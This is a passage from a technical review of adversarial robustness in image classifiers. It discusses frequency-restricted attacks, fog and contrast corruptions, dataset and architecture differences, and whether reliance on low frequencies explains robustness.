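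Enlarging the set of perturbations used in training until it includes fog does not work either. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an ImageNet photograph of a rose hip. The picture still shows a rose hip after noise, motion blur or a change of saturation, each with an ℓ∞ size of 240/255, which is sixty times the usual ImageNet budget. Another change of the same size turns it into an image of a different class, so a network that kept its prediction throughout the ℓ∞ ball of that size would be wrong.

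An alternative to a fixed budget for each frequency is to measure how far a perturbation moves an image towards training images of other classes. The set of allowed perturbations then differs from image to image. A budget based on frequency can separate coarse changes from fine ones, but not a coarse change that looks like fog from one that replaces the object.

### Random changes and worst cases

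Fog and noise are random, whereas a robust feature is defined by the worst case. If a random change has independent components with mean zero and standard deviation b_k at frequency k, it shifts a linear feature by an amount with standard deviation √(Σ b_k² |w_k|²), which is also the expression for the worst-case loss. But the shift is as likely to be positive as negative, so the feature's average correlation with the label stays the same and only the accuracy falls.

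The next table applies both kinds of change to classifiers that use one band each.

| Band and budget | Unperturbed | Random change | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low band, flat (0.2) | 84% | 84% | 79% |
| High band, flat (0.2) | 98% | 69% | 2% |
| Low band, fog-like (1.2) | 84% | 74% | 42% |
| High band, fog-like (0.02) | 98% | 97% | 95% |

A feature can be non-robust by the definition and still be useful under random changes. For example, the high-band classifier is almost always wrong under a flat worst-case attack but is right 69% of the time under random changes of the same strength.

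A random change spread over many frequencies must be much larger than an attack to do the same damage. The most severe Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 has an ℓ2 norm about three times the largest that this ℓ∞ budget allows. Yet if a linear classifier's weights mix many waves and have an ℓ2 norm of one, that noise typically moves its score by about 0.1, while an attack within the budget moves it by about 1.4.

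Randomness weakens fog much less, because fog concentrates its energy in a few waves. A rough model of severe fog is a random change with the same norm, identical in all three colour channels and spread evenly over the 25 waves with at most two cycles in each direction. This change would typically move the score of a classifier that uses only those waves by about 2, which is more than the attack does. This helps explain why a corruption's spectrum matters even though no attacker chose it. The model leaves out fog's uniform shift in brightness and loss of contrast.

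Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, built a worst-case version of the fog corruption. The usual version generates a random cloud pattern with the diamond-square algorithm. They instead adjust the algorithm's parameters by gradient steps until the network outputs a particular wrong class. In their examples, random fog had little effect on a classifier, while the optimised fog caused confident errors.

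They also trained ResNet-50s on a 100-class subset of ImageNet against various attacks. Training with an ℓ2 budget substantially improved robustness to every attack they tested except fog. A network trained against the fog attack itself reached 64.7% accuracy at the largest fog distortion, compared with 86.7% for an ordinary network on clean images. A network can therefore learn features that withstand worst-case fog, but it does not learn them from ℓ2 perturbations.

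A later revision of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), compared random and worst-case changes across many ImageNet models. Accuracy on the common corruptions correlated with accuracy on the unoptimised versions of the paper's attacks. When the attacks were optimised, the pattern of accuracy across models was closer to the pattern for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. A network's accuracy on random fog is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on worst-case fog.

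### Lower contrast as multiplication

A spectrum measures how much of a change lies at each frequency, but not how the change relates to the image. This omission is large for contrast reduction, which subtracts a scaled copy of the image.

The most severe contrast corruption in CIFAR-10-C removes 85% of the contrast. Setting each b_k to 85% of the standard deviation at frequency k gives a perturbation set with the same spectrum. Erdemir and colleagues use sets of this kind, measuring a perturbation by its Mahalanobis distance, which divides the distance in each direction by the data's standard deviation along it. With the 85% set, the correlation of every linear feature with variance one falls by exactly 0.85 in the worst case, whatever the feature's frequency. In the two-band example, the low-band correlation falls from 0.71 to −0.14 and the high-band correlation from 0.89 to 0.04.

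Actual contrast reduction harms linear features much less. It multiplies both features by 0.15, so their correlations fall to 0.11 and 0.13 but stay positive. A linear classifier without a bias term (a constant added to its score) makes no new errors, because reducing contrast shrinks the score without changing its sign. A worst-case perturbation with the same spectrum could change the sign.

The argument needs correcting for the benchmark images because their contrast corruption preserves the mean colour and shrinks everything else. Any weight a classifier puts on the mean colour therefore acts like a bias term. At 15% contrast, the mean colour counts nearly seven times as much relative to the rest of the picture. A classifier that associates blue with ships might label a faded bird against a blue sky as a ship. Adversarial training could make this worse by increasing reliance on the lowest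 frequencies.

Another possible explanation is that networks trained on noise miss faint patterns because their units have higher thresholds. Suppose a unit responds only when a pattern is strong enough. In an ordinary network, the threshold might be a tenth of the pattern's usual strength, so the unit would still respond at 15% contrast. In a network trained on noise, the threshold would need to be higher, say half the usual strength, to keep the unit from responding to the noise, and the unit would then not respond at 15% contrast. This would fit Ford and colleagues' finding that stronger training noise further lowers accuracy on low-contrast images. Both explanations are inferences from how such classifiers work, and testing them would require measuring the units' thresholds and the weight on mean colour.

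### Attacks that use only low frequencies

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tested whether ImageNet defences withstand worst-case perturbations made only of low frequencies. At each step of an iterative ℓ∞ attack, they deleted all but a block of low-frequency DCT coefficients from the perturbation. One setting kept 128 by 128 of the 299 by 299 coefficients, or about 18%. As controls, they ran attacks that kept the same number of high-frequency, middle-frequency or randomly chosen coefficients.

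The low-frequency attacks outperformed all three controls, so restricting the search to fewer dimensions can't explain their success. They did worse than the unrestricted attack against an ordinarily trained network, but better against an adversarially trained one when the attacker could take only a single step or had to make the network predict a particular wrong class. They were about as effective against the adversarially trained network as against the ordinary one, whereas the unrestricted attack was much more effective against the ordinary one. Adversarial training had therefore protected the network well against typical perturbations but very little against low-frequency ones.

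All five defended networks under attack relied on the same adversarially trained network. One was that network alone, and the other four, based on leading entries to a 2017 competition, put a denoiser, a smoothing filter or random image transformations in front of it. These additions gave almost no extra protection against low-frequency attacks. The shared network was trained with an older method, which takes some of its training perturbations from other, fixed networks, and its architecture differed from the ordinary network's. The results may therefore not apply to ImageNet networks trained with PGD.

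A low-frequency perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget lies in the full ℓ∞ ball, so a network that withstood every perturbation in the ball would withstand it too. Sharma and colleagues suggest that low-frequency robustness may be inherently difficult, or that the attacks used in training rarely produce low-frequency perturbations. If the second explanation is right, the attack used in training matters as well as the set of perturbations it is supposed to search.

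On CIFAR-10, the same restriction to low frequencies made attacks weaker. Sharma and colleagues attacked the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which misclassified 12.9% of clean images. With a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on 54.6% of images when it could use all 32 by 32 frequency coefficients, and on 26.5% when it could use only the lowest 4 by 4. They attribute the difference from ImageNet to the small size of CIFAR-10 images, which leaves little variety of frequencies. PGD training may also have covered the low frequencies better, and the experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

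The low-frequency perturbations on ImageNet were visible at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, while the unrestricted ones were hard to see. Perturbations with the same ℓ∞ budget can therefore differ in how visible they are.

### Attacks that training did not include

Robustness to one set of perturbations can decline as robustness to another improves. When Kang and colleagues raised the ℓ∞ training budget from 4/255 to 32/255, the network's score against ℓ∞ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, where 100 means as robust as the best networks trained against that attack. Its average score against six other attacks, including fog, snow and image warping, fell from 42.3 to 31.8.

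Adversarial training still gives some protection against attacks not used in training. Kaufmann and colleagues measured average accuracy under eight such attacks. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 scored 10.0%, and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 scored 13.9%. ConvNeXt-V2, a much larger and newer network without adversarial training, scored 19.2%, even though an ℓ∞ attack reduced its accuracy to zero. Its architecture and training data also differed from those of the ResNet-50s, so the comparison does not isolate the cause of its higher score.

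Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, tested CIFAR-10 networks on twelve attacks. A network trained against the ℓ∞ attack with the usual budget of 8/255 scored 51.0% under that attack but only 6.3% under StAdv, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern to it. The network withstood all twelve attacks on just 1.3% of images.

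In another experiment, Dai and colleagues trained one network against ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuned it against warping and finally against ℓ∞ attacks. The table shows its accuracy under each attack after each stage.

| Latest training attack | ℓ2 attack | Warping | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 69.7% | 2.1% | 28.4% |
| Warping | 45.5% | 54.5% | 6.1% |
| ℓ∞ | 70.5% | 11.2% | 41.6% |

After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the network had gained robustness to one attack and lost much of its robustness to another. The conflict is only partial, because when Dai and colleagues fine-tuned the first network on whichever of the ℓ2 and warping attacks did more damage to each image, it scored 57.1% under the ℓ2 attack and 58.7% under the warping attack. They did not measure which features the network used at each stage, so the results support the claim that robustness depends on the choice of perturbations,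 but not the more specific claim about frequency.

Adversarial training can also make a model robust only to the attack method used in training. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) reports that after adversarial training with PGD, PGD attacks fooled five detectors of faked images at most 0.3% of the time. The fast gradient sign method, normally a weaker way of searching the same kind of ℓ∞ ball, succeeded between 7% and 43% of the time. Unless the two attacks had different budgets, the detectors had learned to resist the patterns that PGD produces but not all the perturbations in the ball. *Learning to Verify* (2026) likewise warns against drawing conclusions about robustness from a single type of perturbation.

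## How the shift depends on dataset and architecture

Much of the evidence that adversarial training shifts a network's sensitivity from high frequencies to low ones comes from convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. In experiments on other datasets, adversarially trained networks are also most sensitive to lower frequencies, but many normally trained networks are not especially sensitive to high frequencies to begin with. These results only partly support the view of some researchers that the shift is a general effect of adversarial training and the reason it works.

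### The claim and its evidence on CIFAR-10

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, make the strong form of the claim, that adversarial training makes a network robust because the network learns the dominant information at low frequencies. They adversarially trained a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. The network needed little fine detail, since its clean accuracy fell only from 76.7% to 74.2% when they kept just the central 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 Fourier coefficients of each test image.

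The same filter raised accuracy under a PGD attack from 43.1% to 46.1%, but this is weaker evidence. A much milder filter, which kept the central 28 by 28 coefficients, raised accuracy under another attack from 39.8% to 61.1%. This large a gain suggests that the researchers computed the attacks without the filter. An attacker who knew about the filter could avoid the frequencies it removes.

Huang and colleagues also measured the ratio of the low-frequency part's strength to that of the rest in the output of the network's first layer. This ratio started near 1 in both networks and rose to 2.03 during ordinary training and 6.36 during adversarial training. However, they counted only the average of each output map as low-frequency, so even a single broad wave counts as high-frequency. The result therefore shows that the average became more dominant, but not that the network shifted from fine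 patterns to coarse ones.

A better test compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the same filtered images. Krishnamachari and colleagues ran this test on several architectures besides the ResNet-50 described earlier, and on CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but a hundred classes. The filter keeps frequencies of up to seven cycles per image.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary, unfiltered | Ordinary, filtered | Adversarial, unfiltered | Adversarial, filtered |
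|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 89.9% | 30.2% | 72.3% | 68.4% |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 27.6% | 82.0% | 75.9% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.0% | 19.3% | 81.9% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 14.1% | 58.8% | 50.0% |

The ordinary networks lost 60 to 75 percentage points, and the adversarially trained ones lost less than 9. So on these small images, the shift away from fine detail is large and occurs in more than one convolutional design. On the ImageNet subset, the same kind of test showed little difference between the two ways of training.

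### Attacks restricted to chosen frequencies

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that the frequencies of a perturbation depend on the dataset, and object that the strong claim is a generalisation from CIFAR-10. They trace part of the claim's appeal to early defences that blurred or compressed images before classifying them. Those defences had some success, mostly on CIFAR-10, which encouraged the belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise.

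To test this, they built a version of PGD that uses only chosen DCT frequencies. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and takes the DCT of that gradient. It sets the coefficients outside the chosen set to zero, transforms the result back into pixels, and moves each pixel by a fixed amount in the direction of the sign:

step = α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇_x L) ) )

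Here D is the DCT, α is the step size, and M is a mask that keeps the chosen coefficients and sets the others to 0.

The sign step partly undoes the restriction. Taking the sign of a smooth wave turns it into a square wave, whose sharp edges add other frequencies. For a wave with two cycles across 32 pixels, about 82% of the energy stays at two cycles and about 10% moves to six, with the rest at still higher frequencies. Energy can also move to lower frequencies, because waves too fast for the pixel grid appear as slower ones. For a wave with 12 cycles across 32 pixels, about 15% of the energy ends up at four cycles. Coarse patterns can therefore contribute a little to the success of an attack labelled "high-frequency".

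Maiya and colleagues kept the sign step so that their method would also work with AutoAttack, a standard group of attacks with automatic step sizes. Their ℓ2 version rescales the filtered gradient instead of taking its sign, so it stays within the chosen frequencies.

They used the restricted attack to measure a network's accuracy when the attacker has only one frequency available. Low accuracy means the network is vulnerable at that frequency. The frequencies are numbered from 0 to 63, in the coarse-to-fine order that JPEG uses for its blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. This scale is relative to the pixel grid, so a wave that repeats every eight pixels has four cycles across a CIFAR-10 image but 28 across an ImageNet image 224 pixels wide.

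A second measurement uses unrestricted PGD. Maiya and colleagues take the derivative of the network's highest class score with respect to the perturbation, and call its DCT the perturbation gradient. Since the network's input is the image plus the perturbation, this derivative is the gradient with respect to the pixels, evaluated at the attacked image. The perturbation gradient is therefore similar to the Fourier sensitivity of Krishnamachari and colleagues, but it keeps every coefficient separate instead of adding up whole rings, so the larger number of waves at high frequencies can't inflate the result. The published maps are contrast-adjusted to bring out faint differences, so they show which frequencies matter more but not by how much.

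### Which frequencies are vulnerable on each dataset

Maiya and colleagues applied both measurements to ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes and images 64 pixels wide. They used an adversarial budget of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the other two. On ImageNet they used a form of adversarial training that needs less computation because it reuses each gradient calculation to update both the perturbation and the network.

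On CIFAR-10, the results agree with the strong claim. High-frequency attacks damaged the ordinary network most, while low-frequency attacks damaged the adversarially trained one most. The perturbation gradients also shifted from high to low frequencies.

On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, adversarial training did not reverse the order of the vulnerable frequency bands. It raised accuracy under attack across the whole spectrum, but the overall trend from low to high frequencies stayed the same. The ordinary networks' perturbation gradients were already strongest at low to middle frequencies, and they became more concentrated there after adversarial training.

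These results contradict the strong claim about which frequencies networks use before adversarial training, but not the claim about which they use afterward. Krishnamachari and colleagues similarly found that gradients shift from middle to low frequencies on ImageNet and from high to low on CIFAR-10. The shift on ImageNet is smaller, and it can't consist mainly of giving up the finest patterns if the ordinary network hardly used them.

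Maiya and colleagues checked this last point by removing frequencies during ordinary training. They divided the 64 frequencies into four equal bands. For each training image, they deleted a random selection of the frequencies in one band, then tested the trained network on complete images. They trained 36 networks per dataset, one for each combination of nine deletion rates and four bands. Deleting 90% of the lowest band reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet.

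The number of classes complicates the comparison with CIFAR-10, because a network that has to distinguish only ten classes may need less information. This doesn't undermine the results for the highest band, since deleting nearly all of it had little or no effect on the two datasets with more classes, where lost information should matter more. Ordinary networks for those datasets evidently don't need the highest quarter of the frequencies.

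The dispute also covers the occlusion score, a direct measure of reliance defined as the change in a network's output for a class when one frequency is deleted from the image. Earlier work on CIFAR-10 found that adversarial training moved high scores from high frequencies to low ones, and took this to explain robustness. Maiya and colleagues repeated the measurement on TinyImageNet and ImageNet. Normally trained networks already had higher scores at low frequencies on these datasets, and adversarial training changed the scores at every frequency.

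Their findings can be consistent with those of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, whose ImageNet margins grew most at high frequencies, because the largest gain can occur where a network was already least vulnerable. Suppose that training raises the low-frequency margin from 1 to 4 and the high-frequency margin from 10 to 40. The high band gains ten times as much, but the low band is still easier to attack. Accuracy under a fixed budget would not reflect most of the high-frequency gain. An attack of size 2 would already have failed against a margin of 10, so raising that margin to 40 could not improve accuracy under that attack.

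### Image size and image content

ImageNet images are seven times as wide as CIFAR-10 images, which could change which frequencies matter. To check, Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images before training. The perturbation gradients kept the same general pattern, so image size alone does not seem to explain the difference between datasets. They also found the same difference when they repeated the measurement with VGG-16, an older convolutional architecture, and with an unrestricted ℓ2 attack.

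CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, make a cleaner comparison because their images are the same size. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) found that the energy of SVHN images is concentrated in a narrow range of low frequencies, while that of CIFAR-10 images is more spread out. Networks trained on the two datasets differed in a similar way. Accuracy fell much faster on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 as the researchers removed more low frequencies from the test images, but faster on CIFAR-10 as they removed high frequencies.

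In Fourier heat maps made with waves of norm 4, the ordinary SVHN network was vulnerable at low frequencies but not at high ones, whereas the CIFAR-10 network was vulnerable at both. Bernhard and colleagues used a different architecture for each dataset, which could explain some of the difference. But Krishnamachari and colleagues found a similar contrast using a ResNet-50 for both datasets, so the images must account for much of it.

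A training method based on frequency can have very different effects on different datasets. Bernhard and colleagues trained networks to give similar outputs for an image and its low-pass version. On SVHN, the best of these networks reached 41% accuracy under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. On CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class dataset built from ImageNet, every network trained this way scored 0%.

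On the ImageNet-based dataset, Bernhard and colleagues also built attacks against networks trained on high-pass images and tested them on an ordinary network. These attacks worked poorly even when the high-pass filter had removed only the lowest frequencies, those with fewer than about five cycles. This fits Maiya and colleagues' finding that coarse patterns matter more on ImageNet. The evidence is indirect, though, because an attack built for one network can fail on another for many reasons.

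### The effect on blur and fog

If adversarial training changes an ImageNet network's use of fine detail only slightly, it should help little on blurred images. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested this on 25 ImageNet classes, using only ResNet-50s and applying the common corruptions at severity level 2 of 5.

| Training | Clean | Defocus blur | Motion blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
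| Ordinary | 84.6% | 59.2% | 71.4% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 84.8% | 38.8% | 61.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 58.4% | 67.0% | 13.7% | 18.5% |

Adversarial training did not improve accuracy on either kind of blur. Relative to clean accuracy, the adversarially trained network lost about as much on blurred images as the ordinary one. Adversarial training also lowered accuracy by 31 points on fog and 22 on contrast, compared with 3 on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Yin and colleagues found smaller losses on fog and a clear benefit on blur after correcting for clean accuracy.

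This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single shift from fine to coarse patterns explains both the gains and the losses, because a smaller shift should then produce smaller losses on fog. The distinction between sensitivity and reliance may resolve this conflict. Blur removes detail, so it tests how much a network relies on that detail, and by this test adversarial training changed little on ImageNet. Fog adds a coarse pattern, so it partly tests sensitivity to low frequencies, which did rise as a share of total sensitivity. Reduced contrast adds no new pattern and needs a separate explanation, such as a network's failure to respond to faint versions of the patterns it uses.

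Gaussian augmentation did more harm on these 25 classes than on CIFAR-10. It lowered accuracy on defocus blur by 20 points, whereas Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network classified Gaussian-blurred images more accurately after training on noise. The drop is consistent with the low-pass results on the same classes, where Gaussian augmentation made the network rely more on fine detail.

### Convolutional networks and transformers

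Vision transformers don't share the small sliding filters that make convolutional networks vulnerable to single waves, so their vulnerable frequencies might differ too.

Chen and colleagues compared convolutional networks and transformers by applying low-pass filters to clean and attacked images. They gradually widened the filter to let through higher frequencies and measured the gap in accuracy between the two sets. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, there was almost no gap when only low frequencies remained. As the filter widened, accuracy on the attacked images rose to about 40%, then fell to zero once the finer parts of the perturbation came through. Three kinds of transformer already had a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points at low frequencies, and it grew quickly as the filter widened. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks work through middle and high frequencies in convolutional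 networks but through low and middle frequencies in transformers. They report the same pattern on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and with four different attacks.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, using attacks that directly alter an image's Fourier transform. In their experiments, transformers relied more than convolutional networks on low frequencies and on phase, the part of each Fourier coefficient that sets the wave's position. This reliance could make transformers more vulnerable to attacks aimed at particular frequencies.

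The filtering test has a weakness, however, because a narrow filter removes most of the image as well as most of the perturbation. If a network can't recognise the clean image after filtering, attacking the image can't lower its accuracy much further, so the gap will be small whatever the perturbation contains. Krishnamachari and colleagues' results show that ordinary convolutional networks are very inaccurate on strongly filtered CIFAR-10 images. A transformer that recognises blurred images better would show a gap with a narrower filter, even if the attack affected both networks at the same frequencies.

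Image size could have a similar effect. ViT-B/16, one of the three transformers, divides an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so researchers usually enlarge CIFAR-10 images sevenfold, to 224 by 224 pixels, before using it. This confines the original content to roughly the lowest seventh of the frequency range. If Chen and colleagues did this, "low frequency" for their transformers would include detail that counts as high-frequency for their convolutional networks.

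The weakness of the filtering test may also help explain a disagreement about TinyImageNet. Maiya and colleagues found convolutional networks most vulnerable there at low to middle frequencies, whereas Chen and colleagues point to middle and high frequencies. Maiya and colleagues confined each attack to one frequency, which left the rest of the image intact, so their measurements do not depend on whether a network can recognise a blurred picture.

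In another experiment, Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by combining the low frequencies of an attacked image with the high frequencies of its clean version, and the other way round, so that the network always received a complete image. The middle and high frequencies of the perturbation did most of the damage to an ordinary ResNet-18, while the low and middle frequencies did most of the damage to an adversarially trained one. This recent, more careful test confirms the reversal, but again only on CIFAR-10 and with a convolutional network.

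Measurements on ImageNet do not support a simple rule that transformers are more sensitive to low frequencies than convolutional networks are. Krishnamachari and colleagues found that an ordinarily trained vision transformer was sensitive to both middle and high frequencies, while Inception v3, a convolutional network, was more sensitive to low ones. Several other convolutional networks, including a ResNet-18, were sensitive across most of the spectrum, though less so at the high end. The convolutional networks thus differed from one another about as much as the two families are supposed to differ.

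In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, perturbations against an ordinary ViT-B/16 on ImageNet had stronger middle frequencies than those against an adversarially trained one or a classifier built on a diffusion model's internal features. These spectra suggest that adversarial training shifts the transformer from middle frequencies towards lower ones, much as it does the convolutional networks studied by Krishnamachari and colleagues.

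The researchers scaled each spectrum separately to run from 0 to 1, so the spectra can be compared by shape but don't show how vulnerable each network is. The spectrum for the diffusion features is harder to interpret because the diffusion model works on a compressed version of the image. An attack has to pass through the compression network, so some of the frequencies in the perturbation may reflect weaknesses of that network instead of the diffusion features.

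### Transformers fine-tuned on blur and noise

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* tests a ViT-B/16 after training on low-frequency and high-frequency corruptions. The paper uses both "adversarial" and "low-frequency" in unusual senses, so it doesn't settle how adversarial training affects transformers at each frequency.

The researchers applied Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise to 10,000 ImageNet pictures, at one of three strengths, and continued training the network on them for up to ten epochs. This "adversarial" training involves no attack, so the noise version is a form of Gaussian augmentation.

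The low-frequency corruption in the experiment is Gaussian blur, which earlier sections treat as a high-frequency change because it removes fine detail. The low-frequency label refers to what remains in the blurred image, which is mostly low frequencies. The strongest blur used, with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, halves the strength of a wave with 10 cycles across a 224-pixel image, leaves only about 8% of a wave with 20 cycles, and barely affects the broadest waves. The experiment did not include fog or lower contrast, the corruptions for which the frequency account predicts losses.

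With the labels corrected, the experiment compares blur, which removes fine detail, with noise, which adds random patterns to it. Fine-tuning on the strongest blur raised accuracy on newly blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but fine-tuning on one corruption did not help with the other. If training on noise had taught the transformer to classify from coarse patterns alone, its accuracy on blurred images should have risen too.

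Krishnamachari and colleagues' convolutional network also did not improve on blurred images after training on noise. That study used ImageNet images too, so the dataset may matter more than the architecture here.

An analysis of the transformer's internal activity also suggests that fine-tuning changed little. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They measured how similar the active features were for a clean image and its blurred version. Fine-tuning on blur raised accuracy on blurred images by 10 points but barely changed the distribution of these similarities. The transformer may have learned to make better use of features it already had, without replacing fine ones with coarse ones.

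## Whether relying on low frequencies makes a model adversarially robust

Adversarial training makes networks harder to attack and, at least on small images, more reliant on coarse, low-frequency patterns. This reliance could cause the robustness. But adversarial training could also produce the two separately, or networks could become robust for some other reason and rely on low frequencies as a result. Comparing existing networks can't distinguish these possibilities. A better test is to push a network towards low frequencies without adversarial training and see whether it becomes harder to attack. Such experiments have mostly produced small gains in robustness, no gains, or gains with another plausible explanation, so low-frequency reliance is probably a minor cause at most.

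### Evidence from hybrid images and blurring

Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, argue that a preference for low frequencies partly explains robustness. They began with two networks trained on both labelled images and brain recordings. The first, a ResNet-18, learned to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 images and to represent the same pairs of images as similar that the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice does. The second, a VGG-19, learned to classify greyscale TinyImageNet images and to predict the responses of neurons in monkey V1.

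To measure which frequencies a network prefers, Li and colleagues built hybrid images that combine all frequencies up to a chosen mixing frequency from one image with all higher frequencies from an image of another class. When the mixing frequency is low, a network usually predicts the class of the image that supplied the high frequencies. When it is high, the network predicts the class of the image that supplied the low ones. The reversal frequency is the mixing frequency at which both classes are equally likely to be predicted. A low reversal frequency means a few low frequencies are enough to outweigh all the higher ones. The reversal frequency measures preference between conflicting frequency bands, which Burgert and colleagues distinguish from reliance.

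They also searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that would get each image classified as a randomly chosen wrong class. The half-power frequency is the frequency below which half of that perturbation's energy lies. It would be about 0.40 cycles per pixel if the energy were spread evenly over all waves. The finest horizontal or vertical stripes have a frequency of 0.5. The table gives both frequencies in cycles per pixel.

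| Network | Average smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency | Reversal frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 1.34/255 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18, mouse V1 | 3.09/255 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| VGG-19, ordinary | 1.93/255 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| VGG-19, monkey V1 | 2.64/255 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

With the mouse data, an attacker needed more than twice the perturbation, and the network clearly shifted towards low frequencies. With the monkey data, the required perturbation rose by 37%, but the half-power frequency barely moved. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey V1 also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency. They estimate that its neurons prefer about 16 cycles per image at the image sizes used in the recordings, compared with about 3 for mice. The two experiments also differed in architecture, images and training method, so the contrast between species is only suggestive.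 Still, the monkey result is an early sign that robustness can rise without much shift in frequency.

The main comparison covered colour CIFAR-10 networks, of which six were ordinary, seven were adversarially trained and two were trained to withstand common corruptions. All the robust networks had lower half-power frequencies than the ordinary ones, and attackers tended to need larger perturbations for networks with lower half-power frequencies. The robust networks also had lower reversal frequencies. This is good evidence that reliance on low frequencies is associated with robustness, but seven of the networks got both properties from adversarial training, which could have produced each separately.

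Li and colleagues therefore added two networks trained without adversarial examples. One was a ResNet-18 behind a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels. The other kept only the 512 strongest of the training images' 3,072 principal components. In photographs, the strongest components are mostly coarse patterns. They chose the blur width and the number of components to keep clean accuracy around 90%, similar to that of the other robust networks. Both preprocessing steps lowered the half-power frequency, and Li and colleagues conclude that blurring defends against attacks as well as common corruptions.

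Accuracy on the common corruptions was highest at an intermediate level of blurring. On a 32-pixel image, the weakest blur tested halves the strength of a wave with six cycles, the chosen blur halves that of a wave with four, and the strongest halves that of a wave with two. Most of the other networks, apart from those trained for corruptions, lay close to the curve relating reversal frequency to corruption accuracy in the blurred networks. So on CIFAR-10, reversal frequency alone predicted corruption accuracy fairly well.

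Reversal frequency predicted much less on ImageNet. An intermediate amount of blurring again worked best, but the other networks lay farther from the curve. Two adversarially trained networks had lower reversal frequencies than the ordinary network and still did worse on the common corruptions. Li and colleagues attribute this to the two networks' low accuracy on clean images. That can't be the whole explanation if the networks resembled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 that Rusak and colleagues tested, which lost far more accuracy to fog and contrast changes than its clean accuracy could explain.

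### Why removing high frequencies is a weak defence

A filter in front of a network changes the network's input, but not necessarily how the network classifies. The Gaussian blur of 1.5 pixels reduces a perturbation with eight cycles across a CIFAR-10 image to about 6% of its strength, but leaves one with a single cycle almost unchanged. The filter therefore protects against fine perturbations, but gives no protection against coarse ones unless the network is also insensitive to them.

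This is why Yin and colleagues did not expect JPEG compression to stop worst-case attacks. Several groups had proposed it as a defence because they assumed that adversarial perturbations are mainly high-frequency.

Low-pass filtering helps little even against random noise. Yin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network behind a filter that kept only 45 by 45 of the 224 by 224 frequencies. Because Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly across frequencies, the filter removed about 96% of it. Accuracy on noisy images rose only from 44.9% to 49.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 76.2% to 70.8%. A network trained with Gaussian augmentation, which removes nothing from the input, reached 69.6% on the same noise. Either the ordinary network's errors came mostly from noise in the band that the filter keeps, or the filtered network became more sensitive in that band. Either way, the network needed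 to learn to tolerate perturbations at the frequencies it still used.

Li and colleagues' attacks on their blur network accounted for the blur, because the blur layer passes gradients back to the image. But *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, by Shao, Ren and colleagues, points out that such a layer also changes the gradients used in both training and the attack. A gain in robustness could then come from smoother gradients rather than from the network's preference for coarse patterns. Training a network to prefer certain frequencies without leaving a filter in place avoids this problem.

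### The width of the frequency channel

An alternative view is that a network should use the same frequencies as people do, rather than simply prefer low ones. In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) measured those frequencies with critical band masking, a method from hearing research. They added noise to one frequency band at a time and measured how much was needed to disrupt recognition.

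The researchers converted ImageNet photographs to grey, cut the contrast to 20% and added noise in one of seven spatial-frequency bands, each an octave wide, so its highest frequency is twice its lowest. Fourteen people and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories. For each band, the researchers found the noise level at which accuracy fell to 50%, then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The width of this curve, which they call the channel, measures how many octaves are vulnerable to noise.

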